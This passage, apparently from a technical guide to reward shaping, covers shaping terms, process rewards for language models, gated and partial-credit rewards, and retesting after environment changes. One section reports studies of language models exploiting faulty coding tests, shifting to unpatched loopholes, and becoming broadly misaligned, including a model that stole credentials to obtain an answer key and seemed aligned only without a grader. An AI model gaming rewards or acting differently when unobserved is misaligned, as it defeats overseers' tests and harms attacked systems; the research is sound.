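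A shaping term can still affect training through stored experience after the designer removes it. If a replay buffer holds a million transitions with their shaped rewards, 90 percent of them still include the term after 100,000 new transitions. Storing the task reward and the shaping reward separately lets the program drop the shaping reward from every stored transition at once. Emptying the buffer also works, but it discards useful experience.

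A neural network may fail to learn even from the right rewards and varied experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they collected 100 moves and updated the agent on them 100,000 times before returning to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new moves.

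A second experiment separated the effect of the network from that of the data. An agent that made nine updates per move performed badly. The researchers then gave all its experience to a new agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, but the first network could no longer use them.

One remedy is to periodically reset the last layers of the network, or all of a small one, while keeping the stored experience in the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's average score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762, with the best and worst quarters of the results excluded. On 26 Atari games, a third algorithm's score rose from 0.380 to 0.478. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset badly hurt performance.

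These experiments had no shaping term, so they don't show how often shaping causes this kind of damage. But they suggest how to find the cause when a habit persists. The designer can first remove the old shaping rewards from the buffer, then raise exploration, and finally reset the last layers. If only the reset helps, the problem is in the network. If a reset agent relearns the same habit from the task reward alone, the shaping term probably didn't cause it.

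### Language models that learned to exploit a reward

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* includes something close to a removal test on a language model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model on faulty coding tests with three known loopholes for about 180 steps, by which point 40 percent of its attempts exploited one. They then switched a copy of the model to a complete set of tests. This corrects a faulty reward instead of removing a shaping term, but it also tests what earlier training leaves behind.

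Exploits fell to 6 percent of attempts within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. The researchers also showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the faulty tests would accept it and why. But the model still scored highly on all three answers for about 73 percent of them. When the researchers restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploits reached 25 percent of attempts in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

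The faster relapse fits the idea that the model kept what it had learned about the loopholes, but by then it had also had about 260 steps of coding practice. A fairer comparison would use a model trained for equally long on the complete tests before switching to the faulty ones. The result still suggests that the removal test could usefully include switching the term back on briefly and measuring how fast the habit returns.

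Closing only some of the loopholes did not stop the exploitation. When the researchers closed two of the three, the model moved to the remaining one, which it exploited in 49 to 61 percent of attempts within 60 steps. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated regulation, where a program patches each loophole the model finds. Over 100 rounds, later outputs often kept the same exploit but looked more compliant. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the model adapted to the wording of the patches. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

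Other behaviour may persist. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit rewards also became more misaligned on separate tests, behaving in harmful or deceptive ways. This independently replicated an effect from earlier work, including MacDiarmid and colleagues' November 2025 study at Anthropic of reward exploitation in production training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic study found a model was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

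Dubiński and colleagues examined this kind of persistence in models trained on insecure code without reinforcement learning. After GPT-4o had received this training, they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original training, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with none from a model that had never seen the insecure code. This rate is low and came mainly from two of the eight questions, but a test that used only ordinary questions would have missed it.

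Tests for reward exploitation need a context where the model can gain a score. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. In simulated security tests, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, but it seemed aligned when there was no clear grader. The post describes no later corrective training, so it doesn't show whether this behaviour would persist once the exploitable rewards were removed.

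One way to prevent the wider misbehaviour is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. This reduced misalignment in *Shallow Beliefs*, but the instruction can later trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated the instruction in testing, about 12 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs, and about 22 percent if it had trained on another model's.

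## Testing intermediate rewards for language-model agents

Developers of language models also use shaping terms, usually called process reward or partial credit. A model that solves maths problems may receive a score for each reasoning step as well as a reward for the right answer. These step scores often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to predict whether each step is correct. An agent that searches the web or edits code may receive points for calling a tool or filling in a required field. Many rewards also include terms for the length or format of the output.

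### States, loops and completion

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the steps written so far, and the action as the next step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead defines each action as a single token, which is a word or part of one.

Under either definition, the state never repeats because every action makes the text longer. Without discounting, any step score is therefore a difference of potentials, where the potential is the total points collected so far. A search for positive cycles finds none. The fault appears at the end of the episode, where the potential should be zero but still equals the total points collected. For practical purposes, a loop in a conversation is a series of steps that earns points without bringing the model closer to an answer.

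When the state is defined as the files in a code repository, an agent can return to exactly the same state by deleting a function and writing it back. If it earns points each time a test starts to pass and loses none when the test breaks, it can repeat this loop for more points until it runs out of tokens.

Completion also needs a definition. In *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), an attempt passes only if the agent submits its workspace and a strict program accepts it. One agent built a complete data warehouse but failed because it used up its token budget before submitting.

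### Step scores that add up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and a process reward model added at most 1 for each step. With the answer reward alone, accuracy on the MATH test rose from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data and later fell further.

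The model had learned to write more steps. One response, with a return of 146, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and continued with single words and an emoji. Even a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, so 39 such steps earn more than a correct answer. Checking the completion inequality before training would have revealed this problem.

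The way Gao and colleagues labelled their training data probably contributed. They marked a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A pointless step leaves a problem as solvable as before, so this method tends to mark it correct.

They also ran a test that needs no training. They took correct solutions and added nonsense steps at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence, then compared the return with the original's. With the plain step scores, the padded versions had higher returns in the first two cases. A fixed penalty per step did not prevent this, since any filler step that scores more than the penalty still raises the return. Dividing by length failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

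Two repairs, Clip and Delta, passed the test. Clip replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score below η are penalized and all others get zero. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and the last step gets zero. The rewards for a whole response then sum to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

With both repairs, accuracy was 31.4 percent, less than a percentage point above training on answers alone. The repairs clearly stopped the step scores from doing harm, but the scores then added little on this model.

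### Scoring the worst step

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to summing the step rewards. In their experiments, steps that only discussed the problem scored well and incorrect attempts to solve it scored badly, so the model learned to think without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 updates. They replaced the sum with the minimum, so a response is worth only as much as its lowest-scoring step.

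An invented example shows what each rule rewards. An honest solution has five steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. A second response repeats the first step ten more times, a third adds ten filler steps scoring 0.2 each, and a fourth is only "Thank you", which scores 0.9. Clip uses a threshold of 0.7.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
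| First step repeated | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Filler added | 5.8 | 0.39 | 0.2 | −5.3 | 0.9 |
| "Thank you" only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad, but further steps can lower the minimum and never raise it, so the safest response is a short one that attempts nothing. After 270 updates, the model trained on minimum scores alone began to answer "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless sentence highly even when no solution follows. Clip has the same weakness on its own, though Gao and colleagues always combined it with the answer reward.

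Cheng and colleagues addressed this by checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems. Their best saved model then averaged 53.3 percent on five maths tests, compared with 49.3 for minimum scores alone and 48.3 for answer checks on every problem. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, AMC23. On the other four, the averages are 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3, in the same order. Two other benefits are better supported. The answer checks prevented the late collapse, and runs with step scores needed about 30 percent as many updates as runs without them to reach the same accuracy.

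Later work found that other ways of combining scores have exploits of their own. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward of

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict),

with both parts coming from a reward model. The model learned to split easy operations into many small steps. If four of five steps are correct, splitting those four into 16 raises the share from 0.80 to 0.94. A different design divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model then put its whole solution into a single step. The most accurate design gave a step credit only when its own verdict agreed with the verdict on the whole solution, but it also needed a penalty to prevent splitting.

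*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct penalty for repetition. A model that repeats early steps without reaching the exact answer loses 0.3, but its total score can't fall below zero, so an attempt that has scored only 0.2 loses only 0.2. Repetition still increases the total if it adds more than 0.3 before the penalty.

### Length and format terms

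Length terms usually reward something that tends to accompany good work. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, reports that a reward for longer reasoning produced blank lines and repeated steps. The revised reward increases with length in stages and gives zero to outputs with more than five consecutive line breaks. The line-break rule blocks only one kind of filler.

A reward can also favour longer outputs without having an explicit term for length. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model lists words for the emotions in a video, and longer lists match more of the correct words. The paper proposes three length penalties, which all equal 1 when the model's list is no longer than the correct one. If the correct list has 4 words and the model gives 8, the penalties are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.67. Suppose that going from 4 words to 8 raises the match score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the match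 score is multiplied by the penalty, the first two reduce the longer list's score to 0.16 and 0.40, but the third reduces it only to 0.53, which is still higher than the shorter list's 0.5. A designer can check whether longer lists still score higher by applying the penalties to recorded outputs before training.

Format rules can work better as conditions for receiving any reward than as bonuses. Without such rules, Rahman and colleagues' model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave it the maximum score, while accuracy on the real test fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by giving zero reward to any output that did not contain exactly one answer or that had text after the answer.

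### Paying only when the goal is met

Gating extends this idea from format to success. If S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, B is the intermediate score between 0 and 1, and β is its weight, a simple gated reward is

R = S(1 + βB).

A failed attempt earns nothing, however many tools it called or fields it filled in.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) adopted a correctness gate after a search agent exploited a reward with several components. Verma doesn't recommend dropping the other components, because an agent trained on answer quality alone collapsed, while one trained on several rewards did not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on how the code runs.

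*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training with and without a gate. Its model writes specifications, which are formal statements of what a program does. The reward is 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if a verifier proves that the program meets the specification, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs. The model receives the reward for each stage only if the previous one succeeded. Without the verification stage, the share of wrong outputs that the specifications ruled out rose from 22.2 to 29.4 percent. But fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began, so the higher score was of little use.

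Gating on final success often leaves a weak model with nothing to learn from. Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, a gated reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a 5 percent success rate and eight attempts per task, this happens in about 66 percent of groups.

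### Ranking every pass above every failure

Hu and colleagues keep partial credit for failures. They generate each task from a hidden, correct solution, so a program can compare the agent's files with the right intermediate results. The potential Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum over stages of the work. A stage gets no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct total built on a wrong table earns nothing. The agent's reward is

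R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25Φ(s_T),

where s_T is the final state of the files. The second term is the sum of the changes in Φ, multiplied by 0.25, so destroying work and rebuilding it gains nothing. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

This deliberately gives up policy invariance. Potential-based shaping would preserve it by setting the final potential to zero, but then every failed attempt would earn the same total, as under the pass-or-fail reward. In a trial on one kind of task, all 192 attempts earned zero under the pass-or-fail reward, while Φ varied among the attempts in each of the 24 groups.

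For a model with 9 billion parameters, training with Φ took 9.0 GPU-hours per update, compared with 16.7 for training on passes alone. The average score on 18 test tasks was 0.29 with Φ and 0.25 without it. The model trained with Φ solved two of the tasks (11 percent) at least once in five tries, and the model trained without it solved one (6 percent). The evidence for the saving in computation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gain in ability.

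Another experiment rewarded agents with Φ itself on every turn instead of the change in Φ. These agents took longer and more often ran out of space before submitting, as expected when they are rewarded for staying in a good state.

### Is the ordering enough when success is rare?

A reward that ranks every passing attempt above every failing one can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy that passes only sometimes is judged on its average reward. Hu and colleagues show that their reward can give the less successful of two policies a higher average if their success rates differ by less than 0.2. Their 27-billion-parameter model passed about 3 percent of the tasks before training, so even a several-fold improvement could fall within that margin.

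Suppose an agent has reached Φ = 0.78 and can finish only by attempting a risky rewrite, which lowers Φ to 0.26 if it fails. Hu and colleagues observed both of these values. Stopping gives a reward of 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.195. If the rewrite works with probability q, attempting it gives an expected reward of 1.25q + 0.065(1 − q), which is higher only if q is above about 0.11. Under the task reward alone, attempting the rewrite would be better whenever q is above zero.

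A gated reward is much stricter. With β = 0.25, it can rank a less successful policy above a more successful one only if the former succeeds at least 80 percent as often as the latter. A policy that never passes always receives zero reward.

Hu and colleagues reply that a reversal close to the limit requires one policy to nearly finish the task when it fails and the other to get almost nothing done when it fails. This is probably uncommon, since an agent that gets further should usually pass more often. They also judge every model by its pass rate and train a comparison model on passes alone, so a serious distortion should be visible.

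Lowering the weight from 0.25 would shrink the margin, to about one percentage point at a weight of 0.01. But GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so the weight cancels in a group with no passes. Such a group pushes the model towards partial progress just as strongly with a small weight as with a large one. The 0.2 limit applies to average reward, so it doesn't cover this effect. At a 3 percent success rate, about 48 percent of groups of 24 attempts contain no pass.

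The ordering also depends on a reliable judgment of success. Rahman and colleagues combined step share with a verdict from a model that could be wrong. The combined reward gave at least 0.6 to every accepted solution and at most 0.4 to every rejected one, yet it produced the least accurate model of the four designs they compared. Gating also depends on a reliable judgment, because a false pass earns the intermediate points too.

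Partial credit therefore makes most sense while most groups contain no passing attempt, and gating makes more sense once passes are common. When training with partial credit, the designer should record the pass rate and the average Φ of failed attempts. If failed attempts get closer to completion while the pass rate falls, the reward is probably favouring safe failure.

### Repeated actions

The simplest check is to count repeated phrases in the model's output before and after training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.5 for a story-writing model before training, 13.6 after training with one reward and 7.5 after training with another. The model that scored 13.6 also inserted stray non-English tokens into its stories, a problem someone would have to read the stories to notice.

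*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar check to the reward of an agent that answers questions by searching. If a search finds irrelevant or insufficient evidence, the agent earns 0.10 for trying a new query but loses 0.05 if the query nearly duplicates an earlier one. Two queries count as near-duplicates when their token F1, a measure of shared words, exceeds 0.7. Two five-word queries therefore trigger the penalty if they share four words (F1 of 0.8) but not if they share three (0.6).

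The penalty applies only after a failed search, so an agent that repeats a successful search loses nothing and earns another 0.20 if the checker finds no fault in the step. These points have no cap, so six extra clean steps earn more than a correct answer, which is worth 1. The agent can also earn points by making a false claim and then retracting it. It gets 0.05 for the detected contradiction, 0.15 for the retraction and 0.20 for the corrected step, the same total as for two clean steps. Ji and colleagues saw no fake retractions in runs of 200 updates, but they warn that longer training could produce them.

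The full reward raised exact-match accuracy from 32.1 to 35.4 percent on the Qwen model used to tune these amounts, but lowered it from 28.1 to 25.4 percent on a Llama model. A designer who changes the model should therefore repeat the comparison with the task reward alone.

A repetition check is more reliable as a monitor than as part of the reward. When Cheng and colleagues gave zero reward to correct answers that their detector marked as highly repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

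### Empty but valid outputs

The designer should also score some outputs that contain no work, such as an empty response, an untouched set of files or a blank form. *Chart-RVR* adds 0.5 to the reward when a model's table data contains the labels "columns" and "rows". Taken literally, this rule would reward a table with both labels and no data.

In *SpecRL*, the specification "ensures true" is valid for any program, so it rules out nothing. Without a special rule, it would earn 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to such trivial specifications, but they didn't test the effect of this rule separately. If the rule only matches fixed phrases, a model could avoid the zero by stating that a value equals itself.

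Hu and colleagues require every task to pass this check before they use it. The untouched files and 14 scripted attempts at cheating must all score zero, and the program that measures progress shares no code with the one that decides whether an attempt passes.

### Step points that rise while success doesn't

The last check is to plot intermediate rewards and task success separately, as in any probe run. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques resembling human ones. Late in training, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, because it was repeating identical critiques. One of Verma's rewards also rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

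The plot needs frequent measurements. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, long repetitive answers first passed the answer check at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 updates, so a designer who looked only at these copies would have seen a healthy model and then a collapsed one.

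## Retesting after the environment changes

When a shaping term passes a test, the result applies to the environment, discount factor and kind of agent used in that test. When designers later move walls, add actions, lengthen episodes or transfer agents from simulators to robots, they have to work out which results still hold and which tests to repeat.

The invariance theorem still holds after most changes to the environment. Its proof only adds up potentials along a trajectory, so it applies to any dynamics (the rules that decide which state follows each action), provided that its conditions on the discount factor, terminal states and time limits are still met. Conversely, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards agree on every choice between gambles over trajectories from the same state, including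 gambles that no policy could produce, only if the rewards differ by a potential-based term and multiplication by a positive number. With few exceptions, any other safe shaping term is safe because of some fact about the environment or the task, and a change can make that fact untrue.

### Two changes in the corridor

Suppose the five-cell corridor has gates that open only to the right, so an agent that tries to step left stays in place and earns nothing. The one-sided bonus b is then harmless at any size, because the agent can collect it at most four times, and walking straight to the goal collects all four as early as possible.

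If the designer removes the gates, the agent can pace. From cell 3, pacing between cells 3 and 2 forever returns γb/(1 − γ²), while entering the goal returns 1 + b. Finishing is better only if

b < (1 − γ²)/(γ² + γ − 1).

The formula applies when γ is above about 0.62. Below that, pacing is never the better policy. The formula gives the limits found earlier, about 0.268 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0205 at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.1 is therefore safe at γ = 0.9 with or without the gates, but becomes unsafe if the designer raises γ to 0.99, even if the reward stays the same.

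The potential-based term is safe throughout if the designer also updates its γ. If the learner uses 0.99 and the term still uses 0.9, every move adds an extra −0.09Φ(s′), which penalizes the agent for being in high-potential cells. With the original potentials, walking to the goal from cell 0 still returns 0.837, while staying put returns 0. If the potentials were more than about 7.3 times as large, staying put would be better.

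### Which tests to repeat

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | New loops appear, or old ones stop costing anything | Search for exploits, compare the best policies again, collect a new sample of moves |
| Map | Distances in the potential are out of date | Recalculate distances, replay a good route, run a probe |
| Starting states | The agent starts where it has never practised | Evaluate from the new states, including any that can't reach the goal |
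| Discount factor | Endless loops are worth more, or the term uses the old γ | Recalculate every loop and update the term |
| Time limit | Waiting or crashing changes rank | Compare trajectories again, check the potential at the limit |
| Ending conditions | A new terminal state has a nonzero potential, or quitting pays | Check terminal potentials, script waiting and quitting |
| Time step | Rewards per step add up faster or slower | Convert γ and the per-step rewards, compare trajectories again |
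| Action set | A new action shortens a loop or reverses progress cheaply | Search for exploits, run the arm with shaping terms alone |
| Reward normalisation | The terms change in relative size, or every step gains a constant | Log each term after scaling, script waiting and quitting |
| Learning algorithm | The designer had tuned the term to the old algorithm | Run all three arms, try other shifts of the potential |
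| Agent strength | A stronger agent can carry out an exploit that a weaker one couldn't | Run the shaped and shaping-only arms at the new size |

In theory, changing the starting states is the mildest change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a reward inferred from behaviour is guaranteed to carry over to any choice of starting states, but that no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary dynamics or discount factors. An optimal policy is best from every state, so it doesn't matter where the episode begins. But a trained agent is rarely optimal everywhere, so the table still includes an evaluation for this change.

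If the designer halves the time step, γ should become √γ, and a reward of c on every step should become c/(1 + √γ). At γ = 0.9, the new values are 0.949 and 0.513c. The only change a potential-based term needs is the new γ.

Dividing the whole shaped reward by a fixed positive number is harmless. Subtracting an average reward is riskier because it shifts every step's reward by the same amount, which can make waiting or quitting worthwhile in tasks that end.

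### When the walls move

After the map changes, shaping with a potential based on the old distances still doesn't alter which policy is best, but it can steer a learner the wrong way. Suppose an agent stands beside a door, three moves from the goal, and the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the goal. The designer then closes that door and opens another one four cells along the wall. The goal is now seven moves away, and each of the first four moves lowers the potential because it increases the old distance to the goal.

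If the potential still uses the old map and γ = 0.9, each push against the closed door gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.03, while the first step towards the new door gives 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.06. After four moves, the discounted shaping total is 0.103 for pushing and −0.159 for the right route. The right route makes up the difference at the new door, where one step gives 0.52. Over a whole episode, both behaviours collect 0.3 in shaping, and the successful agent also gets a task return of 0.531. But an agent that has never gone through the new door has experienced neither the 0.52 step nor the task return.

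A quick test is to replay a good route on the new map and list the moves with negative shaping rewards. Here four of the seven moves have negative rewards, so the designer should recalculate the distances before training.

The code can also go out of date if it stores shaped rewards by state and action. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) points out that if each action always leads to the same next state, a shaped reward can be rewritten as a reward for the state and action alone. The rewritten version depends on the old dynamics. In the corridor, a stored table would give 0.175 for stepping right in cell 2. If a wall later blocks that step and the agent has to go round, pushing against the wall still earns 0.175 every time, or 1.75 in total, while finishing by another route returns at most 0.5. If the reward were calculated from the state the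 agent actually reaches, each push would earn −0.05.

### Rewards that agree only in the old environment

Good behaviour in the old environment is weak evidence about a reward's effect in a new one. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that chooses to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. To put numbers on the example, suppose one reward gives 1 for each of those outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Under both, the matching leftward moves get the negatives of these values. Choosing right earns 1 on average under either reward, so an agent on the slippery grid has the same reason to go right. If the grid stops being slippery, the first reward still favours going right, but the second favours going left.

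Skalse and Abate's general theorem concerns rewards inferred from behaviour. For a wide class of models of how behaviour depends on reward, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment, measured by STARC distance. This is true even if the dynamics differ in only one state. A similar result holds for a change of discount factor. These results describe the worst case among all possible rewards. A designer who wrote the shaping term is in a better position, because they can calculate the reward it gives under the new dynamics. The theorem is more relevant to terms learned from data.

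A more modest aim is to cover the changes the designer expects. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a definition from Fu and colleagues (2018), in which a reward is "disentangled" over a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. A designer can write down such a set, for example the corridor with gates, without gates and with a random slip, and solve each version with and without the shaping term.

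### Features that never mattered in training

A new environment may also contain things that nobody considered when writing the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants instead of a full definition of it. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment:

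P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return),

where the expected true return is what an agent trained on the written reward would earn, and β measures how good the designer is at this job. Reversing the calculation gives a range of plausible true rewards. If two of them would produce the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no grounds for preferring either.

In their example, a robot has to cross a grid to a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The written reward had no penalty for lava, so a robot that followed it literally could drive straight through. Another robot considered a sample of plausible rewards and planned for the worst of them, which made it avoid lava in the simple versions of the task. It also did better than the literal robot when it had only raw sensor readings with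 no label for lava. Both robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, since the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it requires solving a planning problem repeatedly.

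A designer can apply the main idea without the method by listing the features each shaping term depends on and marking those that were absent or never varied during training. Passing tests is no evidence that the weights on these features are right. Tests in the old environment also can't determine which of two features a term should reward if the two always rose and fell together. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program uses them all to infer a probability for each plausible true reward.

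### A permanent test suite

Repeating tests is much easier if the designer has kept them. Software developers turn old bugs into regression tests, which they run again after every change, and a designer can do the same with exploits.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) provide a useful historical model in *DERAIL*. Their suite tests programs that learn from human demonstrations or preferences, using tiny environments that each check one ability or one common fault. They recommend keeping each task narrow and simple while covering many kinds of failure across the suite.

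In one pair of tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or leave early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should stay in the first task and leave early in the second. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation method on both tasks, with 15 seeds each. Two implementations prolonged episodes regardless of the reward, so they matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. The third had the opposite bias, so testing on either task alone would have made a faulty implementation look excellent.

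Those results are about learning algorithms, but the tasks can also test shaping terms. For example, adding a reward of 1.5 per step changes the −1 in the second task to 0.5, so the shaped reward favors staying when the agent ought to leave. Another task starts the learner on a branch that the expert never visited, so the demonstrations don't show which way to go. A potential learned from the demonstrations would also lack this information.

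A suite for a shaping term could contain the following tests. The thresholds are starting points that a designer should adjust to the task.

| Saved test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Every exploit found so far | Finishing from the same state returns more than the exploit, by at least a tenth of the goal reward |
| Complete trajectories in pairs, with the same start and an agreed order | The shaped return ranks every pair correctly |
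| Small environments that a program can solve | The best shaped policy has zero regret in each one |
| Small environments that need training | Over ten seeds, the average task return is at least 95 percent of the best possible |
| A good route through each current map | No long run of moves has negative shaping rewards |

The margin in the first row guards against small changes. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.25, finishing from cell 3 of the corridor returns only about 0.07 more than pacing, and raising γ to 0.91 makes pacing return more. The designer should save each exploit as a script that reacts to the agent's position, because a fixed list of actions may no longer lead round the loop after the dynamics change.

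A failure in the last row is a warning about learning speed and doesn't mean that the best policy has changed. A failure in any of the first four rows should block training until the designer has explained it. If that failure is in a small environment that requires training an agent, the designer should first check whether an agent trained on the task reward alone also fails.

The suite also needs a rule for stopping a training run. One reasonable rule is to stop if the task return stays below a preset level for three consecutive evaluations while the shaped return holds steady or rises, or if a saved exploit appears in more than 5% of evaluation episodes. The designer then goes back to the last saved agent that passed. If evaluations are independent and each has a 10% probability of falling below the level by chance, a given three consecutive evaluations will all fall below it about 0.1%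 of the time.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a similar rule on a much larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned a complex team video game by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. The aim was to win, but the reward also included signals such as collecting resources and characters dying. The team wrote this reward at the start of the project and made only minor adjustments when the game changed.

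During the ten-month training run, the game's publisher released versions 7.19, 7.20 and 7.21, which added items and abilities and altered the map. The team moved to version 7.21d only eight days before the championship match. Where possible, they introduced each change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from zero to 100%. If the agent's skill rating fell along the way, they reverted the change and tried again more slowly.

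They had learned the value of this from one new action, which let the agent pay to bring a dead character back. When control of this action passed from a script to the agent all at once, the agent used it badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player misused it. Its overall skill dropped significantly.

The project shows that hand-written shaping can keep working across several versions of a game. It doesn't show that the terms would have been safe without supervision, because the agent kept training and the researchers kept measuring its skill by whether it won. Subtracting the opposing team's reward also gave some protection, since a bonus that both teams collected equally canceled out. Berner and colleagues didn't compare the old and adjusted rewards on a new version, which would have been the direct test.

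They also lengthened the agent's planning horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. By the calculation used in the corridor example, this makes an endless stream of small rewards up to 14 times as valuable. A designer who makes such a change should recalculate the return from every loop in the test suite.

### Faults in the simulator

A new version of a simulator may contain a mistake, such as a mistyped mass or a missing force, and a training run is a poor way to find it. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, demonstrate this with Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards. They built a potential from the pendulum's energy, which improved a score for learning speed from −147.8 to −91.3. When they derived the potential from a model with a mass wrong by 100 percent, the score was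 −90.8, and with an error of 300 percent it was −100.5. The agents learned well even with a faulty potential, so their success did not reveal the fault.

The paper's diagnostic uses polynomial invariants, which are formulas that must hold whatever the agent does or quantities that must stay constant. For example, cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 equals 0 for any angle θ, and the total energy of a pendulum with no friction or motor stays constant. The program first checks which formula fails in the suspect simulator. It then recovers the formula that does hold there and looks for a single wrong constant that would explain the difference.

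Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in Acrobot and a simulated arm called Reacher. With noise-free data, the program found all 15, identified the right formula each time and reported no faults in two healthy simulators. It also identified which constant was wrong in all seven cases where one was. With slight measurement noise, it found 12 faults and identified only two of the seven constants, so it is suited to finding wrong constants in simulators but not from real robots' logs.

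A simpler test, which starts both simulators from identical states and compares what happens, detected all 15 faults even with the noise. It can't identify which physical rule is broken, but it is the right test to run first. The invariants can then help locate the fault.

A comparison of environment versions has to look at the first step. The researchers compared 350 pairs of released versions across 11 environments and found no change in the physics. In a simulated double pendulum, some versions differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one step but were far apart later in the run, because the rounding error grew tenfold about every 32 steps. Comparing only the ends of the runs would have led someone to mistake this rounding error for a change in the physics.

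The invariants also have limits. Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2 seconds makes its energy drift more than a 30 percent error in a mass would, so the program needed a step of 0.05 seconds to locate small errors. The program found no usable formulas for walking robots such as Hopper and HalfCheetah.

### From simulation to robots

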